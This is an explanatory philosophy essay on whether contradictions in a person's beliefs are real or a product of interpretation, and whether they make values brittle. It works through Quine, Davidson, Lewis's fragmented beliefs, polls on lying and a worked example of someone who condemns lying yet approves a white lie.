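# Is a contradiction in someone's beliefs real or a product of interpretation, and does it make their values brittle?

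## What does it mean to say that a belief system is contradictory?

A belief system is the set of beliefs that an observer ascribes to one person, or that the members of a community share. To call a belief system contradictory is to claim that its beliefs cannot all be true. Voters make this claim about politicians, anthropologists have made it about religions other than their own, and psychologists have made it about people in general. Some writers infer that if a person's beliefs contradict each other, the person's values must be brittle, meaning that they would break or flip under slight pressure.

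That raises the questions of whether such a contradiction belongs to the person or only to one way of reading them and, if it is real, whether it shows anything about how easily their values would change. Both answers depend on what it means to call someone's beliefs contradictory, which takes more than finding two remarks that seem to clash.

### Inconsistency and incoherence

A proposition is what a believer takes to be the case, such as that it is raining or that lying is wrong, and it can be true or false. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* treats beliefs as attitudes whose contents are propositions. Because of these contents, one belief can support another or rule it out, whereas a pang of unease about lying, considered only as a feeling, does not contradict anything.

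According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), Aristotle held that only statements can contradict each other, not single words. He also noticed that statements can conflict in more than one way. "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" are contradictories, which means that exactly one of them is true. "This dog is black" and "This dog is white" are contraries, which means that they cannot both be true but can both be false, as they are if the dog is brown. Both pairs are inconsistent, and so is any larger set of propositions that cannot all be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

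Under Aristotle's law of non-contradiction, a thing cannot be both so and not so at the same time and in the same respect. People tend to forget these qualifications when they argue. Heraclitus observed that sea water is healthy and unhealthy, but he meant that it is healthy for fish and unhealthy for humans, so the two claims can both be true. Whether beliefs are inconsistent also depends on which logic is used. In classical logic, a proposition and its negation are never both true, and anything follows from the pair. Dialetheists, a minority of logicians, accept a few true contradictions, such as "This sentence is not true", and use logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything. For ordinary beliefs, the choice of logic hardly matters, and classical logic is enough.

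Incoherence is broader than inconsistency. Attitudes are incoherent when they fail to fit together rationally, and inconsistent beliefs are only one case. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A need not believe anything false, but their preferences are still incoherent. In principle, Ludwig notes, a trader could charge such a person a penny for each swap and keep them trading in a circle forever. Philosophers disagree about what unites the cases. *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* proposes that attitudes clash when they cannot all succeed together. On Worsnip's account, in *What is (In)coherence?*, it is part of what incoherent attitudes are that anyone who held them jointly, and saw plainly that they did, would be disposed to give up at least one. A convinced dialetheist is an awkward case for Worsnip, since he may see plainly that his beliefs are contradictory and feel no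 urge to drop either.

Inconsistent beliefs are not always irrational. The logician Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent, but Ludwig does not think this makes Frege irrational, because the flaw was hard to find. An author might also believe every claim in her book but admit in the preface that it doubtless contains a mistake. She knows that her beliefs cannot all be true, yet many philosophers think she is being perfectly sensible, while others think she has broken a rule of rationality for good reasons.

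### How the charge works

Only propositions can be inconsistent, and nobody can directly observe which propositions another person believes. Anyone who claims that a person's beliefs are contradictory must therefore collect what the person says and does, interpret those words and actions as expressing particular beliefs, and then check whether the propositions believed are consistent.

Most of the difficulty lies in assigning contents. Ludwig, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, explains that whether a person accepts a sentence as true depends on both what they believe and what they mean by the sentence. An observer sees only that the person accepts it. An observer who assumes a different meaning must also attribute a different belief, even though the person's behaviour is the same. An interpretation is an attempt to assign beliefs, desires and meanings together, based on what the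 person says and does.

In June 2006, Ipsos interviewed 1,000 American adults about lying for the Associated Press. In Ipsos' *Lying Study* (2006), 52% said that lying is never justified, 42% said that it is sometimes justified, and 5% volunteered that it depends. When then asked about specific situations, 65% said that lying to avoid hurting someone's feelings is often or sometimes okay. The Associated Press' report, *Lying is always wrong, most of the time*, carried a subheading describing the responses as "inconsistent, or perhaps, dishonest".

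Strictly, percentages of a group cannot be inconsistent in the way the subheading suggests. If half of a country believes something and the other half denies it, their opinions conflict, but each citizen may still be consistent. The same goes for the shared beliefs of a community, a point that people who accuse whole cultures of contradiction can easily miss. Here, however, the two figures add up to 117%, so at least 17% of the sample must have given both answers. Ipsos asked the questions again online ten years later (*Lying Topline*, 2016), and 36% said "never justified" while 76% accepted lies that spare feelings, so at least 12% gave both answers. In both polls, the overlap is at least about a third of everyone who said "never".

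### One white lie, three readings

Take one such person and call her Ruth. Ruth says that lying is always wrong. Her sister has just been shown round a friend's flat, newly renovated and hideous, and has told him that it looks really nice. (The flat comes from Terkourafi (2023), in *A Speech-Act Theoretic Analysis of White (Prosocial) Lies*.) Ruth hears about it and approves. An accuser who wants to convict her has to credit her with three beliefs:

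- the rule: every lie is wrong;
- the classification: what her sister said was a lie;
- the verdict: what her sister said was not wrong.

In symbols, L means "is a lie", W means "is wrong" and s is the sister's remark. The rule is ∀x(Lx → Wx), the classification is Ls and the verdict is ¬Ws. The rule and the classification together imply Ws, which contradicts the verdict. As with the eggs, any two of the three are compatible.

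On a literal reading Ruth believes all three, and the contradiction is real. She may never have noticed it, as Frege had not.

On a loose reading, Ruth does not believe the rule as stated. "Always" often means "usually", and people who complain that their train is always late do not withdraw the complaint when it arrives on time. Ruth believes that lying is usually wrong, or that it is wrong when it cheats somebody. She has left out a qualification, much as Heraclitus did with the sea water, so her beliefs are consistent.

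On a narrow reading of "lie", Ruth thinks that every lie is wrong but does not count kind untruths as lies. As Terkourafi remarks, whether white lies are lies depends on how one defines lying, and after centuries of work there is no widely agreed definition. Terkourafi adopts a definition on which people lie if they say something they believe to be false in a setting where others expect sincerity, except in slips of the tongue, metaphor and irony. By that definition the sister lied, though Ruth could object that she did not, because nobody expects sincerity from a guest admiring a new kitchen. Ordinary vocabulary only partly supports Ruth's narrow reading. When Terkourafi asked speakers of a number of languages what they call such remarks, most answers were phrases that include the word for lying, such as "pious lie" or "innocent lie", though the Thai expression means something closer to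 being too courteous.

An accuser should also check exactly what moral judgment people made. *Are liars ethical*, a 2014 article, reports three studies in which people judged those who told lies meant to benefit others to be more moral than those who told the truth. That judgment is comparative, so it doesn't show that they approved of the lies. Someone can think the kind lie is better than the blunt truth and still think both are wrong, so they can add that lying is always wrong without contradicting themselves. The pollsters' wording leaves a similar gap, because they asked whether lying is ever "justified" and then whether it is "okay", and plenty of people forgive things they would not defend.

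The loose reading has a serious problem explaining the people who gave both answers. Interviewers offered "sometimes justified" as well as "never justified", and anyone who thought lying was wrong with a few exceptions could have chosen the first. The narrow reading also has a problem, because the item on the list was "Lying in order to avoid hurting someone's feelings", so people who said this was okay were accepting, at least during the interview, that it was lying. (The Associated Press reporter remarks that people don't like calling such things lies, but the poll did not measure that.) These points favour the literal reading without establishing it, because the general question came before any examples. Someone asked "Is lying ever justified?" may have been thinking of fraud and adultery rather than compliments about kitchens.

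### What "only relative to an interpretation" can mean

Someone defending a person like Ruth may reply that she is inconsistent only relative to an interpretation. This reply can mean three different things, and only one of them casts doubt on whether contradictions are real.

The claim that a contradiction is a product of interpretation may mean that nothing conflicts until somebody has assigned contents. Two ticks on a questionnaire, for example, can't contradict each other until they stand for propositions. This is true but trivial, because the same holds for every other property of beliefs, including truth. A contradiction can still be real, just as people do misspell words even though a word is misspelt only relative to a language.

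It may mean that the evidence fits several readings, though only one of them is right. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The poll leaves us in this position with Ruth, and the remedy is more evidence. We could ask her whether her sister told a lie or whether her rule has exceptions, or we could watch what she does when her own child says something kind but untrue. We would have to interpret her answers carefully, because if she replies "Well, I meant most lies," she may be reporting what she meant all along or repairing a contradiction she has just been shown.

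Or it may mean that no fact settles which reading is right, however much evidence comes in. This stronger claim is called indeterminacy. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language using only the speakers' behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the linguist can only test a translation scheme as a whole, so a change to the translation of one sentence can be offset by changes elsewhere, and rival schemes can fit everything the speakers do. Quine concluded that there is "no fact of the matter" about what the speakers mean. Davidson accepted the rival schemes but drew a milder conclusion. He thought that choosing between them is like choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, and that the real thing is the structure all the schemes describe.

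We can make Ruth's case look like that. Suppose two accounts of her beliefs fit equally well, whatever anyone asks her and whatever she does for the rest of her life. On the first, she thinks all lies are wrong except kind ones. On the second, she thinks all lies are wrong and that kind untruths are not lies. Both accounts permit and forbid the same remarks, and it is not obvious that there is any further fact about which one she "really" holds. But she is consistent on both, so what she means by "lie" may be indeterminate even though her consistency is not, just as the number on a thermometer depends on the scale but whether the water freezes does not. To show that a contradiction is merely a product of interpretation, then, one has to show that interpretations differ over whether the contradiction exists, not just that they differ.

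### Every interpretation, some, or none

We can call an interpretation of someone's beliefs admissible if it fits the evidence and meets any further constraints set by a theory of interpretation. The best known constraint is the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should read a person as mostly rational and mostly right. We can then test an alleged contradiction by asking whether the person's beliefs are inconsistent on every admissible interpretation, on some, or on none.

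If every acceptable reading of a person's beliefs contains the contradiction, it belongs to them as securely as any belief does. If no acceptable reading contains it, the charge is false. If only some do, the accuser has not made the case, and what to do next depends on why the readings differ. If the evidence is merely thin, the accuser should gather more. If no fact could decide between the readings, more evidence would not help, and "she contradicts herself" is neither plainly true nor plainly false. On the poll answers alone, some acceptable readings of Ruth's beliefs contain a contradiction and others do not.

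The model for this is supervaluation, a theory of vague words set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contradiction. Suppose a colour chip is somewhere between red and orange. We can sharpen the word "red" by fixing an exact boundary, and there are many acceptable places to put it. "The chip is red" is true only if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, and false only if it is false on every one. If it is true on some and false on others, as with this chip, it is neither. A rival theory calls a sentence true if at least one acceptable sharpening makes it true. By that standard, Ruth's accuser and her defender would both be right. That describes many arguments about hypocrisy, but it doesn't help us decide whether the contradiction is Ruth's.

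The result of the test depends on which interpretations count as admissible. A strict enough demand for rationality would rule out every inconsistent reading, so everyone would count as consistent. Whoever runs the test therefore has to state and justify the constraints on interpretation.

The test also applies to anyone who defends Ruth as consistent, because that too is a claim about what her beliefs are. A defender who says she did not mean "always", or did not mean "lie", needs evidence for that reading, just as an accuser needs evidence for the literal one. It is easy to reinterpret a belief in this way without noticing. Nautilus' *When Liars Are Perceived as More Moral* (2026), which introduces newer research on lies told for the sake of social harmony, remarks that most people would condemn lying if asked, but that "our true feelings" turn out to be more complicated when someone presses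 them. That may be right, but calling the tolerant answer the true one treats the stern answer as something people merely say. The inconsistency then disappears because the interpreter no longer counts the stern answer as a belief.

### From contradictory beliefs to brittle values

"Brittle values" can mean three different things. Values are fragile to specify if a small error in describing them loses most of what the person cares about. They are unstable in response if a small change in wording, order or occasion changes the person's verdict. They are divergent on reflection if small differences in where a person starts, or in the order in which they think things through, lead to very different final values.

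To infer that a person's values are brittle because their beliefs are contradictory, we first need the contradiction to pass the test above, since one that appears on only some admissible readings is a poor basis for a claim about anyone's character. We also need a link from inconsistency to one of the three conditions, which the meaning of the words doesn't provide. Saying that Ruth's rule, classification and verdict cannot all be true describes three propositions at one moment. We can't deduce from this how she would answer next week or under different wording, where long reflection would take her, or how much a slightly wrong description of her values would lose.

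## Does the interpreter find the contradiction or put it there?

Ruth's accuser may reasonably ask why he should follow the principle of charity. If it is only a courtesy, he can ignore it and ascribe as many contradictions as he likes. Quine thought it was more than a courtesy, and so did Davidson in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). Davidson's reasons lead to interpretationism, the view that the best interpretation of a person determines what that person believes.

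Davidson, an interpretationist, thought that interpreters are usually to blame for the wildest contradictions they report, but that smaller ones can be as real as anything else in a person's mind. He therefore didn't think interpretationism explains all contradictions away, though it can seem to make every belief the interpreter's work.

### The translator's mistake

According to Laugier's *Quine, entre Lévy-Bruhl et Malinowski* (2002), Quine devised his principle of charity while criticising the idea of "prelogical" peoples, who supposedly accept contradictions without discomfort. He starts by asking how anyone could discover such a people.

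Suppose Quine's linguist has translated *tal* as "and" and *mi* as "not", and now finds that the speakers accept sentences of the form "A *tal mi* A". If her translations are right, they believe that A is true and also that it isn't. But she can only have arrived at those translations by watching what the speakers assent to and what they dissent from. Quine proposed these tests:

- a word means "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent;
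- a word means "and" if speakers assent to the compound when, and only when, they would assent to each part.

Suppose a speaker assents to "A *tal mi* A". If *tal* means "and", he must be ready to assent to both A and "*mi* A". If *mi* means "not", anyone who assents to A will dissent from "*mi* A". So he would have to assent to "*mi* A" and dissent from it at the same time. At least one of the two words has therefore failed its test, and the linguist should recheck her translations.

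Quine restricted these tests to short sentences because people lose track of long ones. If a speaker assents to a contradictory sentence forty words long, that doesn't show that the linguist mistranslated "and", because the speaker may have lost track of what the sentence said. So even on Quine's account, people can accept contradictions if they are hard enough to see.

We interpret speakers of our own language in the same way. If we ask a friend whether she is happy and she answers "yes and no", we take her to be happy in one way and unhappy in another. A word-for-word translator could conclude that every Spanish speaker rejects the law of double negation, because *No hay nada* ("There is nothing") contains two negative words. A better translator treats the two words as parts of one negation. Quine held that, past a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker.

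Quine sometimes wrote as if nobody could accept a plain contradiction. But he also held that any statement can be revised, including the laws of logic, and he saw no difference in principle between dropping a logical law to simplify quantum mechanics and dropping Ptolemy's astronomy for Kepler's. If people can give up a logical law, a translator who assumes they never do will sometimes get them wrong. It is safer to conclude that a translator should hardly ever translate people as accepting plain contradictions.

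Dialetheists, who believe that some contradictions are true, are the obvious hard case. Quine would suspect them of giving "not" a new meaning. They can reply that they mean the same thing by "not" as everyone else and have found a few odd sentences for which the usual rule fails. The tests of assent and dissent can't be used to refute them, because anyone who uses those tests already assumes that people never assent to both a sentence and its negation.

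Quine thought a linguist had to go beyond these tests and become bilingual before she could clearly recognise some of the speakers' statements as false. Until then, she would treat each surprising statement as a sign that she had mistranslated it. Dolan (1967), in *A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation*, objected that the theory in *Word and Object* tacitly relies on a regularity in how bilinguals behave, which it neither explains nor makes probable. If bilinguals differed, one might take a statement to express a false belief while another took it to use a word in an unfamiliar way.

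### Why a mind can't be contradictory throughout

Ruth speaks English, so nobody needs to translate her words to find a contradiction in her beliefs. But an interpreter who shares her language still has to separate what she means from what she believes. Ellis explains Davidson's method for doing this in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*. The interpreter assumes, unless there is reason not to, that the speaker reasons as the interpreter does and believes what the interpreter would believe in the same surroundings. Holding these assumed beliefs fixed, the interpreter can work out what each sentence means from the circumstances in which the speaker accepts it.

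The interpreter gives up the assumption when keeping it would make the speaker's meanings too complicated. Suppose a neighbour says "heron" whenever a heron lands on the pond, and one evening says it of a plastic one. An interpreter could decide that by "heron" she means "heron, or plastic heron at dusk", which would make her right every time. It is much simpler to say that she means what the rest of us mean and has made a mistake. Ellis says the interpreter attributes error when adjusting the meanings is no longer enough to keep the speaker rational. Unlike a stricter rule, this kind of charity doesn't make everyone out to be perfectly consistent.

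Davidson begins from agreement because he thinks a belief's content depends on its links to the person's other beliefs, desires and actions, and to the things in the world that cause such beliefs. Someone who believes it is about to rain and wants to stay dry, for example, will tend to take an umbrella. If she also thinks that it never rains but it pours, she will expect a downpour. Links like these help make it a belief about rain rather than about something else.

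If a woman says it is about to rain and wants to stay dry, but leaves her umbrella at home, she may just have forgotten it. But suppose she also hangs out the washing, tells a friend to expect a dry afternoon, and looks baffled when we mention getting wet. At some point we no longer have any reason to think she believes it is about to rain, whatever she says. Someone who claims that a person's beliefs are contradictory throughout has the same problem, because the claim removes the grounds for ascribing any of the beliefs it depends on.

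Davidson needs a standard of consistency that comes in degrees, namely that most of the obvious connections among a person's beliefs hold. A single contradictory pair among a million beliefs would violate strict consistency, but a person could meet Davidson's standard with one contradiction or several hundred. He admitted that he had no definite list of basic principles of rationality, and no line drawn in advance between an understandable flaw and a collapse of thought. He claimed that the more flamboyant the irrationality we ascribe to someone, the less clear it becomes how to describe any of their attitudes.

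If Ruth's beliefs contain a contradiction, it is a small one. Suppose she distrusts known liars, scolds her children for fibbing and can tell a lie from an honest mistake. That is enough to show that she has beliefs about lying, so her defender can't use Davidson's argument to rule out the literal reading.

### Davidson in the wrong house

In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985), Davidson describes walking into his neighbour's house by mistake when he lived in a row of attached faculty houses at Princeton. It was a warm afternoon and the doors were open. He wasn't surprised to find his neighbour's wife inside, because she and his wife often visited each other. He was slightly startled when she offered him a drink, but he accepted. While she was making it, he noticed that somebody had rearranged the furniture, which his wife did from time to time, and then that much of it was new. He realised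 he was next door only when he saw that the room was a mirror image of his own, with the stairs and fireplace on the wrong sides.

Davidson thought he had been irrational by his own standards. He believed, as most people do, that someone who has to keep inventing strange explanations should consider a different hypothesis, and he had failed to do so. Yet he had not believed anything that he took to be contrary to the evidence, since he had an explanation for each oddity as it came up. His beliefs were also strictly consistent with each other, because a man can be in his own living room while a kind neighbour pours him a drink among unfamiliar chairs. Davidson called the fault "inner inconsistency", but "incoherence" would be a better word, since the clash was between a pattern of beliefs and his own principles for forming them.

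The conflict is clearer in a variant of the story. He asks himself whose house he is in, admits that the evidence favours the neighbour's, and still believes he is at home. If he also holds that people should believe what their evidence best supports, his belief directly conflicts with that principle.

Davidson concluded that no factual belief is irrational on its own. Believing that your lottery ticket will win is absurd if you know that you have one chance in many, but it might be sensible if someone who rigged the draw has told you it will win. When we call a single belief irrational, we tend to pick the one whose removal would most easily make the rest consistent. Likewise, if Ruth does believe the rule, the classification and the verdict, the contradiction belongs to all three together. A critic who says that the mistake is her rule, or her approval of the white lie, has gone beyond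 finding the contradiction and chosen how to resolve it.

Davidson argued that nobody can opt out of consistency. When accused of contradicting himself, his father would sometimes say, "I'll contradict myself if I want to," and perhaps he was entitled to if consistency is only one value among others. But Davidson held that anyone who can decide anything already has beliefs and desires, and so already thinks mostly in line with the basic norms. A person who breaks such a norm therefore departs from their own standard, even if they could not state it and have never thought about it. Davidson gave the same answer about someone whose preferences among three houses for rent are circular.

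That would be too easy if "their own standard" only meant "the critic's standard". In "Deception and Division", another essay in the book, Davidson says that having a principle consists mainly in a pattern of thinking that accords with it. He suggests that we might add further conditions, such as that the person conforms more readily when they have more time, less emotional stake in the conclusion, or someone to question them as Socrates would.

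These additions let us check whether Ruth has departed from her own standard or from her critic's. We could show her the three beliefs side by side when she has time to think and no friend's feelings are at stake. If she then feels that one has to go, she was falling short of her own standard. If she still doesn't, we have some reason to doubt that she held all three in the first place.

Davidson concluded from this that a judgment of irrationality can be as objective as any judgment about what someone thinks or wants. If there is a fact about what Ruth believes, there can be a fact about whether her beliefs conflict, but the conflict can't be more definite than the beliefs are.

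### Believing both without believing the conjunction

Quine's linguist could make no sense of people who accept "A and not A", and yet Davidson thought that people really do have contradictory beliefs. To see how both can be right, take his example of a man, D, who deceives himself about his hair. With p for "D is bald" and B for "D believes that", four descriptions are in play:

- B(p): he believes that he is bald;
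- B(¬p): he believes that he is not bald;
- B(p ∧ ¬p): he believes that he is bald and not bald;
- ¬B(p): he does not believe that he is bald.

In the self-deception that interests Davidson, a person believes p and also believes not-p. D's belief that he is bald is painful, so he looks for evidence against it, and in this way the belief helps cause him to believe that he is not bald.

An interpreter can introduce a contradiction through two tempting mistakes when D believes both that he is bald and that he is not. The first is to infer from D's belief that he is not bald that he lacks the belief that he is, moving from B(¬p) to ¬B(p). The interpreter then says both that D believes he is bald and that he doesn't, so the description of D contradicts itself. The second is to combine D's two beliefs into a single contradictory belief, B(p ∧ ¬p). Davidson thought that nothing a person could say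 or do would be good enough grounds for attributing such a belief. If D announced "I am bald and I'm not", we would assume that he was talking about a thinning patch. An interpreter who avoids both mistakes can consistently describe D as having inconsistent beliefs.

Rejecting the second step means accepting that people can believe each of several claims without believing that all of them are true. The author who expects a mistake somewhere in her own book is an example, and her expectation is reasonable. If she is 99% sure of each of a hundred independent claims, she should be only about 37% sure that all of them are true (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

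That arithmetic doesn't help D, though. If someone's degrees of confidence follow the laws of probability, his confidence in p and his confidence in ¬p add up to one, so he can't be confident of both. D must be failing to put together two beliefs that he could put together, and Davidson concluded that we can make sense of this only by supposing that the mind has some kind of compartments.

Ruth is further from the impossible case than D is. An interpreter can adopt the literal reading without crediting her with a pair of beliefs of the form p and ¬p. She would reach an explicit contradiction only if she applied her general rule to her sister's remark and concluded that the remark was wrong, and she may never have done so.

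Davidson also required that the person hold both beliefs at the same time. Someone who believes one thing at breakfast and its opposite by lunch may only have changed their mind. This is another possible explanation for the answers in the lying polls, which asked the general question before the particular cases. A respondent could have said "never", thought about hurt feelings for the first time, and abandoned the rule before answering the next question. We can't tell from two answers a few minutes apart whether she held both beliefs at once or gave one up for the other. A pollster could learn something by repeating the general question at the end of the interview.

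### When two readings are equally good

The plastic heron was an easy case, because one reading was so much simpler than the other. In his paper "Radical Interpretation" (Davidson has one with the same title), David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a person would determine what that person believes, wants and means. Those facts, together with the right constraints on interpretation, may allow only one reading. If they allow several that explain the person's behaviour equally well, Ellis reports, Davidson's view is that each of them captures everything there is to capture.

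Such readings might differ more seriously than Fahrenheit and Celsius do, because Ruth might contradict herself on one and not on the other. Suppose we had the complete record of her life. On the literal reading, she holds the strict rule and contradicts herself, so we would expect her to squirm when someone points out a white lie she has approved. On the loose reading, she says "always" for emphasis, so we would expect her to shrug. The record shows that she squirms about half the time. Each reading then wrongly predicts about half of her reactions, which we would have to attribute to tiredness or mood, and neither reading is simpler overall.

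Daniel Dennett calls the regularities that interpreters pick out "real patterns". Roughly, a pattern in some data is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the short description gets some items wrong. By that standard, the literal and loose readings of Ruth's life could both pick out real patterns. The literal reader has not made the contradiction up, since an invented belief would predict her behaviour no better than chance. But the loose reading also picks out something real, and on that reading there is no contradiction.

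Two readings that predict different things on a given afternoon can't both be right about that afternoon, but over a lifetime they can be wrong equally often, on different days. Counting errors then won't choose between them. A third interpreter might propose that Ruth holds the strict rule on some days and the loose one on others. This reading could fit the record better than either of the first two, but it is more complicated, and it would replace her contradiction with a habit of changing her mind. If none of the three is better overall, Ruth contradicts herself on one admissible reading but not on the others, and nothing further settles whether she does.

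### Must other people think like us?

A rule that favours true and consistent beliefs can make people seem better informed or more consistent than they are. Suppose a colleague spends two weeks away without email, and meanwhile the office's opening time changes from nine to ten. When she returns, she says that the office opens at nine. An interpreter determined to make her right could decide that by "nine" she means ten. Nobody would do this, because we would have made the same mistake. The alternative is to attribute to people the mistakes that we would have made in their place, which Richard Grandy called the principle of humanity.

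The principle of humanity suits contradictions better than a rule that counts errors. We can imagine missing a flaw in a long list of axioms, as Frege did, or explaining away one oddity after another in a neighbour's house. Davidson tells a similar story about a morning on safari in Kenya, after which he remarked to his companion that their guide had a high voice for a man, was oddly named Helen, and had been wearing a skirt. It had not occurred to him that the guide was a woman. We can understand how someone makes that mistake. But we can't imagine reading "it is raining and it is not raining", taking every word literally, and agreeing. So an interpreter guided by humanity will expect to find contradictions that are well hidden or spread across occasions, but will still distrust any reading that contains a blatant one.

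An accuser can't show that the literal reading of Ruth passes easily by pointing out that many people in the polls gave both answers. Whether those people contradicted themselves is the question in dispute, so using their answers as evidence that this is a normal human contradiction would be circular. The principle of humanity does allow the accuser to consider the literal reading, since it is easy to imagine laying down a strict rule with serious lies in mind and then forgetting it in a friend's new kitchen.

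Stephen Stich raises a deeper objection, that under both charity and humanity we ascribe beliefs to people according to how much they resemble us. An interpreter who has known a man for years might be able to follow his very strange reasoning, while another gives up and says that he has no coherent beliefs. If having beliefs depends on likeness to the interpreter, whether this man has any seems to depend on who is interpreting him. Whether someone's beliefs are contradictory would also depend on the interpreter, because an interpreter who reasons badly in some respect would find nothing wrong with a person who reasons badly in the same way.

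Davidson's best reply is that the basic norms don't vary from one interpreter to the next. Anybody able to interpret has beliefs, and so already conforms to these norms on the whole. This shared background lets an interpreter recognise even quite large differences between people. The reply works well for plain logic but less well beyond that, because without a definite list of basic norms we can't tell which disagreements between interpreters it covers. It may fail in cases like the strange man's. Davidson himself wrote that serious deviations from fundamental standards "are more apt to be in the eye of the interpreter" than in the other person's mind, and Stich could quote that line in support of his own view.

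Marcia Cavell, who edited Davidson's book and wrote its introduction, also replies on his behalf. She grants that interpreters can't help using their own standards, but argues that this doesn't make the result subjective, because we have no other idea of what beliefs are really like to check it against.

Many philosophers hold what Ellis describes as the traditional picture, on which beliefs are internal states that a person simply has or lacks, whether or not they fit together rationally and whether or not anyone could work out what they are. Davidson rejects this picture, but Ellis found that he gives little explicit argument that studying interpretation reveals what belief is. The argument he does give appeals to interpretation, so it assumes the point it is meant to establish. Ellis concludes that Davidson starts from a controversial view of the mind and never supports it, but not that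 Davidson was wrong. Cavell replies that we have no other idea of belief. Her reply also assumes the point, since someone who holds the traditional picture already has another idea of belief.

Part of the case for charity holds even if beliefs are internal states. Outsiders still have to work them out from what people say and do, and a reading full of blatant contradictions is probably a bad one. Stich has also criticised Quine's version of this argument, which rests on how probable different kinds of mistake are. He has a point, because our impression that people hardly ever believe plain contradictions comes from interpreters who were charitable to begin with. The linguist's tests are more reliable because they don't depend on how often people believe contradictions. They depend only on her being unable to point to anything a speaker does that would count as assenting to a short sentence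 and dissenting from it at once. So the traditional picture may allow stranger minds than Davidson does, but it doesn't make a plain contradiction any easier to establish from the outside.

### What "only relative to an interpretation" now means

Ruth's defender said that she is inconsistent only relative to an interpretation. In the trivial sense, this means that nothing conflicts until somebody has assigned contents. Interpretationists go further, and Ellis distinguishes two claims they could make. The weaker claim is that a person believes something if and only if an interpreter could read them as believing it. The stronger claim is that being readable in that way is all that believing it consists in. Even the stronger claim doesn't require an actual interpreter. Ruth could have contradictory beliefs that nobody ever noticed, just as a coin lying in a drawer can be worth a fortune. But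 interpretationists deny that there are any facts about her beliefs that no possible interpreter could know.

The defender may instead have meant that the evidence so far fits several readings. On Ellis's account of Davidson, an interpreter who knew everything Ruth would do, and in what circumstances, could know everything she believes. If so, more evidence could in principle always resolve this kind of uncertainty, for example from asking the poll's general question again or spending that quiet evening with her. It also follows that Ruth can't have a contradiction that would make no difference to anything she might say or do. People who think of beliefs as internal states will find that hard to accept.

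If the defender meant that no fact could ever settle the question, interpretationism allows that he might be right. When the best readings are equally good and only some of them contain the contradiction, there is no further fact about what she really believes, and neither he nor the accuser wins. But he has to show that the best readings are tied, and it isn't enough to show that another reading is possible. Showing a tie would take a complete record of a person's life, which no one has ever had, so when a charge against an actual person stays unresolved, the more likely reason is too little evidence.

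## Can a mind hold contradictory beliefs whatever an interpreter says?

On the traditional view that Davidson rejected, Ruth's beliefs are states inside her, and two of them might conflict however anyone interpreted her. Philosophers who hold this view still have to explain what these states are and what makes two of them conflict. Their explanations lead them to different conclusions about whether the same person has contradictory beliefs.

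### Beliefs as stored representations

Representationalists think that a mind stores its beliefs as representations. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view, held that these representations have parts and a grammar, so the thought that dogs bite and the thought that dogs bark share the part that represents dogs. A stored representation counts as a belief because of how it functions in the mind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, assume only that beliefs can be true or false, be caused by perception, and enter into inferences.

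If a mind stores one representation that means P and another that means not-P, it holds contradictory beliefs even if nobody ever interprets it, just as two timetables in a locked drawer can give different times for the same train.

Representations can conflict in form or only in content. If someone stores "Mark Twain was witty" and "Mark Twain was not witty", one sentence is the negation of the other, so a mechanism that compared their forms could detect the contradiction. If someone stores "Mark Twain was witty" and "Samuel Clemens was not witty", the sentences can't both be true, because Twain was Clemens, but comparing their forms wouldn't reveal this. Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat consistency mainly as a matter of form. They point out that if beliefs with the same content can differ in form, a mind could be consistent in form while the contents of its beliefs conflict.

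Contradictory beliefs also seem hard to act on. Bendaña and Mandelbaum ask how you would manage your hygiene if you believed that your bathtub both was and wasn't full of snakes. They answer that people keep such beliefs apart and don't act on both at once.

### Lewis's two maps of Princeton

Lewis writes in *Logic for Equivocators* that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true, but he never believed all three in a single thought.

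Lewis explained that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. His belief about the street belonged to one fragment and his belief about the railway to another, while the belief that they were parallel belonged to both. Once he put the fragments together, he immediately came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west. Fragmentation is the view that one mind can hold several separate bodies of belief in this way. Davidson's compartments kept a painful belief away from a comforting one, but beliefs can be fragmented without any such motive, as Lewis's were.

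Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person would behave. When asked which way is north on Nassau Street, he points at right angles to the street. When asked on the train, he points along the tracks. To get between the street and the tracks, he walks at right angles to whichever one he is on.

A theorist could treat all three beliefs as one inconsistent set, but Egan argues that this would misdescribe Lewis. Lewis acted like someone who used one sensible map of Princeton in some places and a different sensible map in others. He didn't choose directions at random or read up on exotic geometries, as if he thought the town were geometrically impossible, and it's hard to say how anyone would act on that belief. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of a mind like Lewis's to an atlas. On one page the street and the railway both run north-south, and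 on another they both run east-west.

Ruth's three beliefs fit this pattern. She might use her strict rule when she discusses morality and her tolerant verdict when she thinks about her sister, while classifying the remark as a lie both times. Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment includes everything its contents imply. If he was right, the fragment containing Ruth's rule also contains the belief that her sister's remark was wrong. Her other fragment contains the belief that it wasn't, so she believes a proposition and its negation, though never in the same fragment.

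More than one fragment can guide a person's behavior at the same time. Egan retells Robert Stalnaker's example of a shrewd but inarticulate chess player, whom Egan calls Ron. Ron is winning his own game in his common room while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about theirs. We need one set of beliefs to explain his moves and another to explain the advice he gives at the same moment. So we have to distinguish fragments by what a person is doing as well as by where and when they are doing it.

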